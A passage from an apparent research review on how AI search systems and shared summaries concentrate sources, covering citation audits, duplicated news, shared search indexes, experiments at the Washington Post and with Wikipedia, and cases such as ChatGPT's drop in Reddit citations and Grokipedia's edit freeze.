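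In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The Gini coefficient of citations across sites was 0.68 for all four together and ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT. The 25 most popular sites received 23.8% of the citations, and 59.1% of sites received only one. The average coefficient was higher, at 0.715, for the commercial questions that Schulte and colleagues used.

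These results are consistent with each other if each system often cites a few sites, only some of which the others also cite often. Suppose two systems each cite one site four times and three other sites once each, and none of the sites cited once appears in both lists.

| | Gini, each system alone | Gini, both together | Simple overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Different favourites | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

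Each system is equally concentrated in both cases, but an error on one system's favourite site reaches both systems only if they have the same favourite. The four systems that Allaham and Diakopoulos studied look more like the first row, because the combined coefficient was higher than any of the separate ones. The larger combined sample may also have raised the coefficient, but Wikipedia was the most cited site overall and government sites were prominent too. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) summarises an earlier audit by Yang of more than 366,000 citations, which found that providers chose different sources but concentrated their citations in similar ways.

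AI search systems that cite the same website may cite different pages from it. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, the four systems' lists add up to 27,264 pages, of which 26,266 are different. At most 4% of the pages can therefore have appeared in more than one system's answers, though this figure could be too low if tracking codes in the addresses make one page look like two. By the same calculation, between 16% and 48% of the websites appeared in more than one system's answers. An error in one Wikipedia article would therefore usually have reached only one of these systems, while a policy that affected all of Wikipedia would have reached most of them.

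### Why Gini values from different audits don't compare

The coefficient depends on how the auditor collected the sample, so the gap between 0.715 for commercial questions and 0.68 for questions about politics or health is not enough to conclude that commercial questions produce more concentrated citations. Suppose every answer cites Wikipedia and one site that no other answer cites. After five answers the coefficient is 0.33, and after 50 it is 0.48, although Wikipedia has had half the citations throughout. Schulte and colleagues repeated the same 32 questions daily for about 45 days, while Allaham and Diakopoulos asked each of their 712 questions once. That difference alone could produce a gap much larger than 0.035.

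The range of questions also affects how concentrated the citations are. For *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked three free AI products 20 English-language questions about mental health, and the top ten sites received 43.6% of the citations. That share is much higher than in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, where 25 sites received 23.8%, but a system answering 20 related questions naturally cites the same health sites repeatedly.

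Audits can differ even on how often a system cites sources. Perplexity omitted citations from only one of 380 answers about mental health, but from 96% of its answers to the commercial queries in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). In that study, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to brands' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. Comparisons between systems are much more reliable within one audit, where every system gets the same questions the same number of times.

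### AI-written pages among the citations

Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested whether AI had written the cited pages. They could extract text from 19,154 pages, 73% of the total, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true share of AI-written pages among those cited is probably higher. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites known for publishing AI text. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. The share also depends on the questions asked. It was about two in five for ChatGPT in *RAG Collapse*, perhaps because lists are a popular format for low-effort content.

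Only 2.9% of the AI-written pages came from the 25 most cited sites. This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to use a wider range of sources, because the less cited sites that add variety also contain nearly all the AI-written pages. These pages aren't necessarily wrong, but citing them may increase the number of sources without adding evidence.

### Different addresses, same report

People can create the same problem by republishing articles. Suppose GPT cites an AP story about a Senate race on AP's own site, and Claude cites Yahoo's republished copy. An audit that counts web addresses or websites would record two sources and no overlap, even though both models used the same article. The low overlap in the Senate audit therefore doesn't show that the models had independent information.

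Such copies are common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so lacked many of the matching articles. Of 150 matching pairs sorted by cause, in 52 both outlets had used the same agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and 27 were false matches, mostly due to standard text such as login notices.

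AI search systems sometimes cite a secondary source because they can't use the original. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on news that the BBC had reported. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Most models got their correct answers from secondary or derivative sources. The BBC blocks AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore the block, so these differences may reflect compliance with its wishes as much as search quality. When a publisher blocks access, citations may spread across many more sites while the underlying reporting stays the same.

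*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to examining what cited pages say as well as their web addresses. The paper proposes paying publishers whose work AI systems use. The researchers collected the pages that a search engine returned for 1,974 real queries about the war between the United States and Iran, all from one hour in June 2026. A language model split every article into separate facts and comments and grouped those that matched. This let the researchers count how many publishers had carried each fact or comment that an answer cited.

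| | Among the pages found for that answer | Among all pages collected |
|---|---|---|
| Average publishers per cited item | 1.23 | 22.4 |
| Items with only one publisher | 86.2% | 27.2% |

Each fact appeared in an average of 35.1 publishers, compared with 5.6 for each comment, so two agents could cite entirely different publishers for the same fact. An agent that checked its own results for repetition would usually find none, because the other 20 or so publishers wouldn't be in those results. Comparing texts to detect copies, as suggested earlier, would therefore be of limited use unless agents can search a much larger collection.

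A fact with 22 publishers may have come from one reporter or from several working separately, and Mobius and colleagues can't tell which. Publication times help only a little, because only a third of the pages from established outlets had an exact time. When the researchers credited each item to whoever published it first, a small specialised site came fourth, probably because of how it recorded its times. They also deliberately chose a heavily covered story, so 22.4 is probably well above the average for news in general.

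Measured concentration also depends on how credit is assigned. The Gini coefficient across publishers was 0.748 when all publishers that carried an item shared the credit, and 0.885 when the first publisher received all of it. If the earliest publishers were the original sources, these answers depended on far fewer newsrooms than the number of available pages suggests.

None of these studies traces citations back to independent original reports, though tools for doing so are improving. *Infini-News* (2026) is a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles that deliberately keeps duplicates, so an auditor can look for the first appearance of a quotation or statistic. This works for exact copies, but when Metales and colleagues had three AI models reword 200 articles each, their text comparison didn't link any reworded version to its original.

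AI search systems can also give similar answers while using different sources. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared AI overviews from the Chinese search engine Baidu with Google's. The two cited largely different websites, but their answers to the same questions had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 is identical meaning. This is only weak evidence of a common origin, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, and two systems can correctly describe a well-known fact from separate evidence.

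Hidden copies matter most if agents count them as confirmation. Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about invented people. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one report of each, and 71% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a rise that could have been chance, and it accepted none of the claims when a note explained that all three reports reprinted one agency story. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% when a note said they were rewrites of one story. Newer models may do better, though they would still need to know where each report came from.

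### Common search indexes

Systems that cite different pages may still find them through the same index, one of the few large ones mentioned earlier. Companies rarely publish a full list of their search suppliers, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and firms that sell advice on visibility in AI search.

According to Huang, in *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search*, Brave sells access to its index to Meta, Perplexity, Mistral, Cohere and others. The *New York Times* alleges that Brave copied 30 billion pages and sold them to AI companies, according to Manic (2026) in *Brave Sells Its Search Index To AI*. Goodie's *AI Platforms & Models* says that Microsoft's Bing supplies both Copilot and Yahoo Scout, a search product that runs on Claude. It also mentions reports that Claude's own web search uses Brave, though Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed this.

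ChatGPT has a wider mix of suppliers. OpenAI has built its own index, and *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that this index treated sites with and without licensing deals alike. But in September 2026 Peec AI, which sells data on AI search, identified at least eight outside suppliers, some of which copy Google's results. Peec AI's *ChatGPT built its own search index* reports that OpenAI's Nick Turley said the company would need at least five years, even with full access to Google's index data, to learn whether it could answer every query from its own index. ChatGPT and Gemini therefore both seem to depend partly on what Google has indexed, although they look like competitors with separate sources.

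Such dependence can affect even services that have no contract with the supplier. On 11 November 2026, Brave began to disguise the links in its results to stop other services from copying them. A small cooperative's AI chat had been copying these links, and its citations became dead links, according to inference-bot's *Web search* (2026), an automated fault report. The cooperative's search tool also used DuckDuckGo, but DuckDuckGo was blocking it.

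Citation audits can't measure how much AI search systems depend on a shared index. Google's own products can cite very different pages from one another, so low overlap doesn't mean that systems use separate indexes. Citations also don't show which pages are missing from a shared index.

An auditor could instead use pages that are missing from some search indexes. In 2025 the search consultant Aleyda Solis asked ChatGPT about a new page that was in Google's index but not yet in Bing's. *Confirmed* describes how ChatGPT replied with the same snippet that Google was showing. This was a single test of one page, but an auditor could publish hundreds of new pages, record when each one entered each index, and check when each AI product first found it. Products that repeatedly found the same pages at the same time would probably be using the same index, whatever sources they cited.

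## Experiments with people who were given a shared summary

Audits can show which sources an AI answer cites, but not how the answer affects its readers. To measure that effect, researchers can give a summary to randomly chosen people and withhold it from others. Participants in such experiments have included newspaper readers, scientists, judges and people inventing toys.

### AI answers at the Washington Post

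*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that the *Washington Post* ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before it launched its AI answers to the public. The *Post*'s website randomly assigned readers to one of two groups the first time they searched it. In one group, 26,639 readers got an ordinary ranked list of articles. The other 10,922 also got an AI answer above the list that summarised and cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

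Software sorted the archive into 58 topics. Each article a reader opened counted as one unit of information, and so did each AI answer the site displayed. An article that was 60% about politics and 40% about economics added 0.6 to politics and 0.4 to economics. The researchers averaged the topic shares of the articles an answer cited to get the shares for that answer. They defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

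| | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Information on the other 44 topics, per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Readers who saw something mainly about a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Ten most popular topics' share of all consumption | 41.1% | 36.7% |

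Readers with AI answers got 69% more shared information. But each also covered more topics, and the group spread its attention more evenly.

### How readers can have more in common and range more widely

Both can happen when people take in more information overall. Suppose one reader opens an article about the election and another opens one about baseball. With AI answers, each also runs two more searches. The first reader sees answers about a hurricane and housing, and the second sees answers about the election and chess.

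| | Without answers | With answers |
|---|---|---|
| Topics per reader | 1 | 3 |
| Topics in common | 0 | 1 |
| Effective number of topics, both readers together | 2 | 4.8 |
| The election's share of everything read | 50% | 33% |

The two readers now have the election in common, but it makes up a smaller share of what they read. Similarly, total information per reader at the *Post* rose by 82%. Consumption rose by 69% for the 14 shared topics and by 95% for the other 44, so the shared topics fell from about 50% of the total to 46%.

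Part of the increase came from extra searching. Readers with answers searched 29% more often, and they followed one search directly with another 21.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the other group. They read fewer articles per search but 6% more articles in total.

It is less clear why these readers moved towards less popular topics. Lee and colleagues found no sign that they searched for more obscure subjects, or that the cited articles covered less popular topics than the ordinary results for the same query. One possible reason is that people choosing from a list favour familiar subjects, whereas an answer combines several articles, including some the reader would have skipped. On a scale where 1 is the most popular topic, the average rank was about 19.4 for articles in the search results and 19.9 for the answers, but 17.8 for the articles that readers without answers opened. This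 comparison is rough, because readers found some of those articles by browsing, and the researchers had the result lists for only a minority of searches.

### How far the *Post* results go

The 69% figure depends heavily on counting an answer as equal to an article. Answers supplied 98% of the increase in shared information, yet they added only 126 words per reader, compared with 1,827 words in the articles the same readers opened. If an answer counts as half an article, the increase is about 35%. The researchers know that the site displayed the answers but not whether people read them, although readers spent 58% more time on search pages, which suggests that many did.

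The wider range per reader also comes partly from the method. An answer that cites five articles on five topics counts as covering all five, even if four of the articles contributed one sentence each. When the researchers counted only opened articles, the effective number of topics per reader barely changed, from 4.58 to 4.61. The increase was larger when they ran the topic software on the text of the answers, but software fitted to full articles may not classify short answers well. When they regrouped the archive into 72 topics, the increase per reader shrank from 21% to 6%.

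The result for the whole group is smaller than the result for individual readers, but more reliable. Averaging the cited articles can make one reader's consumption look more varied, but it doesn't change the mix of topics across all the cited articles. The group's attention also spread out when the researchers counted only opened articles, and the share going to the ten most popular topics fell from 41.1% to 38.2%.

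It is less clear whether pairs of readers became more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.026 without answers to 0.068 with them. But the researchers scored a pair as zero if either reader had no measured consumption, and 89% of readers had some with answers, compared with 60% without. That difference alone would have more than doubled the average. Among pairs where both readers had some consumption, similarity rose if each article counted towards several topics and fell if it counted towards only one.

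The experiment provides evidence about the narrowing of topics, but not about whether viewpoints narrowed. It also didn't test the answers' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether one error could mislead many readers.

The random assignment had flaws, though probably minor ones. Readers' earlier activity and devices slightly predicted which group they were in, but adjusting for these differences barely changed the results. The *Post* also didn't disclose how its software assigned readers. The US presidential election took place during the experiment, but the main results held when political topics were excluded.

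All the answers came from one newspaper's archive. Lee and colleagues point out that Google or Perplexity could broaden the topics people read about while sending them to fewer publishers.

The readers were also people, who could follow their curiosity to a new subject. An agent usually has one task and may stop once an answer seems sufficient. If so, agents would get less of the extra variety that came from further searching.

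### New Wikipedia articles and scientific writing

The *Post* experiment measured what people saw. Two experiments with Wikipedia went further and measured what experts wrote after a new reference page appeared.

For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) commissioned specialists to write articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover. They published a random half of the articles and held back the rest. They then measured how similar later journal papers were to the articles in each set by comparing word frequencies, giving rarer words more weight. Scientific vocabulary changes anyway, so they needed the unpublished articles for comparison. If papers moved closer to the published articles than to the unpublished ones, publication was the likely cause.

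The journal papers moved closer to the published Wikipedia articles. In an earlier version of their paper, Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one in every 830 words in related journal papers. The effect on any one paper was small, but a new chemistry article had tens of thousands of readers within months and changed hundreds of papers. Scientists also cited a paper more often after Wikipedia listed it as a reference, so the summary led some readers to the originals.

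Counting citations of Wikipedia would have missed nearly all of this influence. Thompson and Hanley mention a finding that only 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly, and universities discourage citing it. AI answers may also draw on a source more than their citations show, as the uncited search results in the chatbot logs suggested.

According to *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), the effect was stronger in developing countries, where scientists may have less access to journals. This fits the argument that people rely more on summaries when originals are expensive. It also suggests that agents without access to paywalled papers will rely more on whatever free summary exists.

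### New Wikipedia articles and judges

A second team used the same design in the Irish courts, where lower courts must follow Supreme Court decisions and judges cite earlier cases to justify their rulings. For *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) had law students and lecturers write Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. Before the experiment, Wikipedia covered fewer than ten Irish cases. The researchers paired decisions from the same year and area of law that had similar citation records, then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other.

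Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022) report in *Trial by Internet*, an earlier account of the experiment, that a search for the decision on Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo almost always returned the published article as the first result.

Across all courts, publishing an article raised citations of the case by 0.12 a month, or 23% of the previous average. This result is uncertain because a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the articles had no effect, and because the earlier account gave a figure of 39%.

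The result for the High Court is much stronger. Citations there rose by 66% relative to the matched cases, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no clear effect. The High Court hears witnesses and establishes the facts, and it had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. Thompson and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the easy source more attractive. This is plausible, but the courts also differ in other ways, and workloads were not randomly assigned.

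The increase is relative to cases without a public article. High Court citations of those cases fell by about 40% to 50% during the experiment, partly because the pandemic reduced the courts' work, while citations of the cases with articles stayed roughly level or rose. Having an article therefore led judges to cite one case more than another that they had previously cited about equally often.

The articles' wording also seems to have carried over into the judgments. Judgments that cited a case resembled its article more closely if the article was public, even after the researchers removed direct quotations from the articles. This suggests that some judgments reflected the students' own explanations of the case. The evidence is weaker than for citations. Depending on the analysis, a difference this large would occur 3.5% to 13.7% of the time if the articles had no effect. The comparison also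 covers only judgments that cited the case, and the articles affected which judgments cited it.

It is unclear who was reading Wikipedia. The researchers argue that at least some of the effect came from judges or their staff. If only the opposing lawyers had used the articles, they reason, judges would have cited the cases more often both as support and as precedents that didn't apply. Supportive citations rose by 0.017 a month and negative ones by only 0.001. But negative citations are so rare that the same percentage increase would have added only about 0.002, so the gap between supportive and negative citations is weak evidence about who used Wikipedia.

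The experiments still provide good evidence that whoever writes a prominent reference page can steer experts, even those with access to the originals. Whitney and Becker showed that editors' choices depended on what the wire offered, but the judges could already read every decision, and the articles only made some easier to find and understand. Supervised students with full access to legal sources wrote the articles, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges would have noticed a misleading one. It also didn't measure whether the articles changed who won any case.

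### Better ideas that resemble one another

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) looked at what people produce when they use the same AI model, whereas the experiments above gave people information to take in. It reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung, who had randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, and outside judges rated it.

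According to Penn Today, ChatGPT users had more original and useful ideas than people who worked unaided or used a search engine, but a new analysis found that their ideas were also more alike. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. All the ideas from people working without ChatGPT were unique, compared with 6% of those from ChatGPT users. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". HR Dive reports that ChatGPT consistently narrowed the range of ideas across five experiments.

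These percentages depend on how similar two ideas must be to count as overlapping, and the toy task is an especially striking example. But the way overlap was measured does not easily explain nine identical invented names.

ChatGPT therefore helps a person who needs one idea, but a group looking for one outstanding idea may do worse if everyone uses it. Suppose an unaided idea has a 5% chance of success and a ChatGPT-assisted idea has a 10% chance. Twenty unaided people with unrelated ideas have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. If twenty ChatGPT users produce only four distinct ideas, their chance is 34%. They would need about ten distinct ideas to do as well as the unaided group.

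Meincke attributed this similarity to the model's own tendencies, telling Knowledge at Wharton that the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution". No shared document caused it. Meincke and Terwiesch recommend varying the prompts, using several models and starting with people's own ideas.

### Why variety rose in one experiment and fell in another

| | What rose | What fell | What the researchers didn't measure |
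|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | Shared information and the range of topics | The most popular topics' share of attention | Whether readers got the same facts or viewpoints |
| Irish courts | High Court citations of cases with a public article, relative to matched cases | No clear fall caused by the articles | The variety of cases and arguments in judgments overall |
| ChatGPT and ideas | The quality of each person's idea | The variety of the group's ideas | Effects of a shared document |

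In the *Post* experiment, the amount of shared information and the concentration of attention moved in opposite directions, as did individual quality and group variety in the experiments on ideas. The two results concern different situations, although they seem to conflict on how AI affects a group's variety.

The most important difference is probably who chose the question. The *Post*'s readers searched for whatever interested them, so their answers covered many topics. In the experiments on ideas, everyone working on a task was given the same question, so there was much less to make their answers differ. If every *Post* reader had asked about the same bus lane, the effective number of topics would have been very small, and many readers would probably have seen much the same answer.

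The AI answers also added to what *Post* readers saw, while the number of articles they opened stayed about the same. In the experiments on ideas, each person submitted only one idea, so any idea from ChatGPT replaced one of the person's own. The sources probably differed too, because the *Post*'s answers drew on a large archive, whereas a model inventing a toy relies mostly on what it learned in training. Wright and colleagues likewise found that models made more varied claims with retrieval than without it.

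The *Post* experiment counted broad topics and the experiments on ideas compared specific proposals, so even identical behaviour could have given different results.

The Wikipedia experiments lie between the two. Judges had different cases to decide, just as the *Post*'s readers had different interests, so they could still look up different precedents. But judges who looked up the same precedent could find the same page and read the same explanation.

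A similar distinction probably applies to AI agents. Shared AI answers may leave the range of topics intact among a thousand agents that work for people with different questions, as with the *Post*'s readers. If all the agents work on one question, shared answers may make their ideas more alike, as with the ChatGPT users who were given a brick and a fan.

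## Cases that show who decides what is included and how a shared source fails

In the experiments above, researchers knew who had received which summary and when. With systems in everyday use, people usually learn that a shared source has changed only when somebody notices odd results and traces them to their cause. Such reports can show how a source fails, but not how often, because nobody counts the failures that went unnoticed or the sources that never failed. The two recent cases below were also noticed partly by luck. Reddit is a listed company whose share price has moved with its citation figures, and a researcher happened to be watching Grokipedia's edit queue when it stalled.

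### Reddit fades from ChatGPT's citations

The discussion site Reddit has long been one of the most cited sources in AI answers. According to Klonick and DiResta, it licenses its content to OpenAI and Google, reportedly for $60–70 million each.

Promptwatch, which sells AI citation tracking, found that Reddit received an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT Search's citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026. Reddit's share fell to about 2.5% on 8 August and below 1% on 14 August. Over the four days from 14 August it averaged 0.52%, 86% lower than the earlier average. OpenAI did not explain the change.

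One possible cause is a change in how ChatGPT searches. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* reports that on 8 August the share of ChatGPT's background searches limited to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, and the average number of searches per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83. This could explain the first dip, but the larger fall came six days later, and the share of single-site searches has been stable since 8 August.

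Another possibility is that OpenAI told the model to avoid Reddit. Willison (2026) looked for such an instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt, the text that a company puts before each conversation, and found none. But OpenAI hides this text, so he had to rely on leaked copies and his own probing.

The fall could also be a measurement error. Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). A second tracking firm's figures make this less likely. In Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026), Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations in three industries fell from 1.94% on 9 August to 0.21% on 16 August. Both dates are after the search change of 8 August, so these figures support a separate, later fall. The number of Reddit citations fell by 81%, less than the 89% fall in share, because ChatGPT also cited more pages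 in total. Both firms could still have made the same error if, for example, ChatGPT had begun to display its sources in a way that their software missed.

Brandlight concludes that only ChatGPT changed, but for the other AI systems it reports the change in total citations, not in citations of Reddit. Promptwatch found that citations of Reddit in Google's products fell by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode. The drop was far steeper in ChatGPT, but it may not have been limited to ChatGPT.

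ChatGPT may also still read Reddit without citing it. *ChatGPT's Reddit Citations Just Fell 86%. Here's Why You Shouldn't Panic* (2026), an article from the marketing agency 97th Floor, describes how Suganthan Mohanadasan examined ChatGPT's search requests in his browser traffic. For commercial questions, ChatGPT made a shortlist of brands and then searched Reddit for opinions about them. In the one conversation where he could check every citation, the model received dozens of Reddit threads and cited none of them in its answer. This fits the donated chatbot logs described earlier, in which uncited results supported many claims. But one conversation can't show whether ChatGPT was using Reddit more or less than it had in July.

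Around the release of ChatGPT 5.6, citations of "10 best" lists fell by about half and citations of comparison pages by about a third, according to Peec AI's data. 97th Floor suspects that OpenAI was acting against marketing content. If so, the change may have made answers better.

The tracking firms have an interest in making citations look volatile, and Brandlight's report advises clients to check their citations every week. The firms also disagree about Reddit's share before the fall, for which 97th Floor lists estimates of 3.83%, 4.5% and 16.7%. It is therefore much clearer that Reddit's share fell than by how much.

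Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell similarly in September 2025, from about 10% to about 2%. The leading explanation was a change at Google, which stopped letting automated tools retrieve 100 search results in one request around 10 September. If OpenAI was buying results from firms that copied Google's, Reddit threads far down the list would have dropped out. The growth adviser Kevin Indig thought this was the likely cause, but the analytics firm Semrush doubted that it could explain the whole fall.

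In the 2025 case, citations of Wikipedia fell steeply in the same days as those of Reddit, as Stan Ventures reports from a dataset of over 100 million citations, so the cause was probably not a decision about Reddit alone. Citations of both sites had also just risen. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic (Do You See That?)* reports that Reddit's citations had grown by 87% since 23 July 2025, to more than 10% of the total. Reddit's share must have been a little over 5% before that rise, so roughly half of the later fall reversed it.

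Stan Ventures describes the same fall as one from nearly 60% to about 10%, because it measures the share of answers that cite Reddit at least once. The two sets of figures are compatible. If every answer had six citations and no answer cited Reddit more than once, a fall from 60% to 10% of answers would reduce Reddit's share of citations from 10% to about 1.7%.

So OpenAI probably decided on the 2026 change, while the 2025 change may have come from Google engineers who weren't thinking about ChatGPT. Both changes affected everyone whose questions ChatGPT would have answered using Reddit, but only firms that had been recording answers for months could see them. OpenAI never indicated that anything had gone wrong, so there was no correction. Reddit told Axios that the 2026 fall had "no meaningful impact" on its business.

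The effect on readers depends on the subject. In Brandlight's data, Reddit's share for hotels and resorts fell from 5.47% to 0.80%, so that category lost a significant source, whereas Reddit's share for consumer goods was only 1.40% to begin with. An official evaluation of a bus lane might not mention that cyclists now find the road frightening, and a local Reddit thread might be the only written record of it.

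### Grokipedia stops updating

ChatGPT stopped citing Reddit while Reddit was still changing every minute. Grokipedia, by contrast, remained available to other systems after its articles had stopped changing.

xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Its model, Grok, had copied hundreds of thousands of them from Wikipedia and added material from elsewhere, according to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. By February 2026, Grok was also making most of the suggestions, as CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports. At first the system was quick, with a median decision time of about three minutes.

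DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, describe how they discovered that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits. They noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics. To test this, they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Grok never acted on it, or on the same suggestion from other users.

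They then collected 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decision from the previous three months. Of these, 13,002 were still waiting for one. To check whether articles were changing outside the queue, the researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

The system seems more likely to have been shut down on purpose than to have broken down under spam, but xAI gave no explanation. About 97% of suggestions were factual updates, and Grok had been accepting about three quarters of those. Grok's own automated suggestions, which made up more than half of the total, had stopped in stages between March and mid-April.

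Outsiders had little information about edits. A public feed had stopped working by early March, and a mass rewrite on 14 March made the log on each page unreliable. The log tied each suggestion to a passage of text, and when the rewrite changed the passage, the log relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to contain them. Some users had noticed within weeks that their suggestions were accumulating, but nobody published a systematic check until August.

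It is uncertain how far the outdated articles spread. An analysis by the search firm Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. But Ahrefs published this in March 2026, before the freeze, so it doesn't measure how much AI systems used Grokipedia once its articles were out of date. An old article is also harmless if its subject hasn't changed, as with the Battle of Hastings, but an agent that used Grokipedia to decide whether SpaceX shares were on sale would have been wrong.

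Grokipedia began updating again in late September, about five months after it stopped, according to Adair, a journalist, but he still found errors in it. One article merged him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002. In a second article, about him alone, he counted 32 errors, only seven of which Grok seemed to have invented outright. Wikipedia's article on him had no errors and was an eighth as long, though it dwelt on trivial events and contained no criticism of his work.

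Grok's merged biography of two men named Bill Adair shows that condensing sources can create an error that none of them contains. Each website Grok used may have been right about the Bill Adair it described. An agent that read those sites separately would have had a fair chance of noticing that there were two men. An agent that read only the merged article would have had to catch the error by noticing that a fact-checker was unlikely to have managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970.

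### Markets that acted on a false report

An outdated encyclopedia misleads people gradually, but two episodes in financial markets show how quickly a false report can take effect when many readers act on it at once.

In September 2008, a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy appeared among the most popular stories on the website of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*. It was early on a Sunday, when very few clicks could put a story on that list. Google's crawler followed the link, found no 2002 date on the article and listed it as new. The next day, 8 September, someone at an investment newsletter found it in a search and sent a summary to Bloomberg terminals, the screens on which traders read news. United's shares fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes, and the Nasdaq exchange halted trading in them. After United denied the report, the shares recovered most of the loss but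 closed about 11% below the previous day's price.

Software made the early mistakes in this chain, but a person made the one that moved the price. Someone at the newsletter could have found out how old the article was by calling United.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took control of the Associated Press's Twitter account. Shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, they posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell by about 1% within a few minutes. The AP and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices returned to near their earlier level within minutes.

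Many commentators blamed programs that read headlines and trade on them. The speed of the fall fits this explanation, but human traders were reading Twitter too, and other programs don't read news but sell when prices drop. Price movements alone can't separate these causes, so neither episode shows how much of the fall came from programs acting on a false report.

Both corrections were quick for reasons that mostly don't apply to research agents. Anyone could check whether the White House had exploded, and anyone who knew the truth could make money by buying underpriced shares. A person who knows that an agent is wrong about a bus lane can't profit in this way from correcting it. Agents could check another source, such as the AP's own news wire, in about a second, which is an advantage over the traders of 2013, but they would still need a reason to do so.

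### Access, deals and choice of tool

Most decisions about what to include are standing arrangements, so they don't make the news. In June 2024, Reddit changed its robots.txt file to ask every crawler to stay away. Willison (2024) reported that a Google testing tool seemed to receive a different file, and that Google had become the only search engine that still worked on Reddit. He thought Google's licensing deal was the likely reason, though neither company had confirmed it. After such a deal, what an agent can find depends on whose index its search service uses. Even an excellent agent may never see the site if its developer can't afford a licence.

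A newspaper's paywall keeps out agents without a subscription, but its findings may still reach them through a free site that retells the story. The newspaper has good reason to charge, since subscriptions pay for the reporting, but the paywall can leave agents relying on the retelling and any errors it introduced.

Some deals supply data for training models. Klonick and DiResta describe an auction in August 2026 that Google won for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt US carrier. Google would pay $10 million for about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, with personal information removed. The sale was not yet final when they wrote, and nobody outside Google knows how it would use the records. They worry that a model that learns about business from such records may learn mostly from businesses that failed, because working companies don't sell their internal emails.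 A bankruptcy court's job is to get money for creditors, and it has no reason to ask whether the records are representative.

The choice of search tool is also moving from people to models. Tay distinguishes AI search products that follow a fixed sequence, in which the designer decides what to search, from agents that decide each time. A common standard, the Model Context Protocol, now makes it easy to connect an agent to many search tools, but the agent still chooses which ones to use. The model that ignored Tay's library search had a working connection to it, so a library could pay for a collection, connect it correctly and still have no influence on what agents read.

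### Writing to be cited

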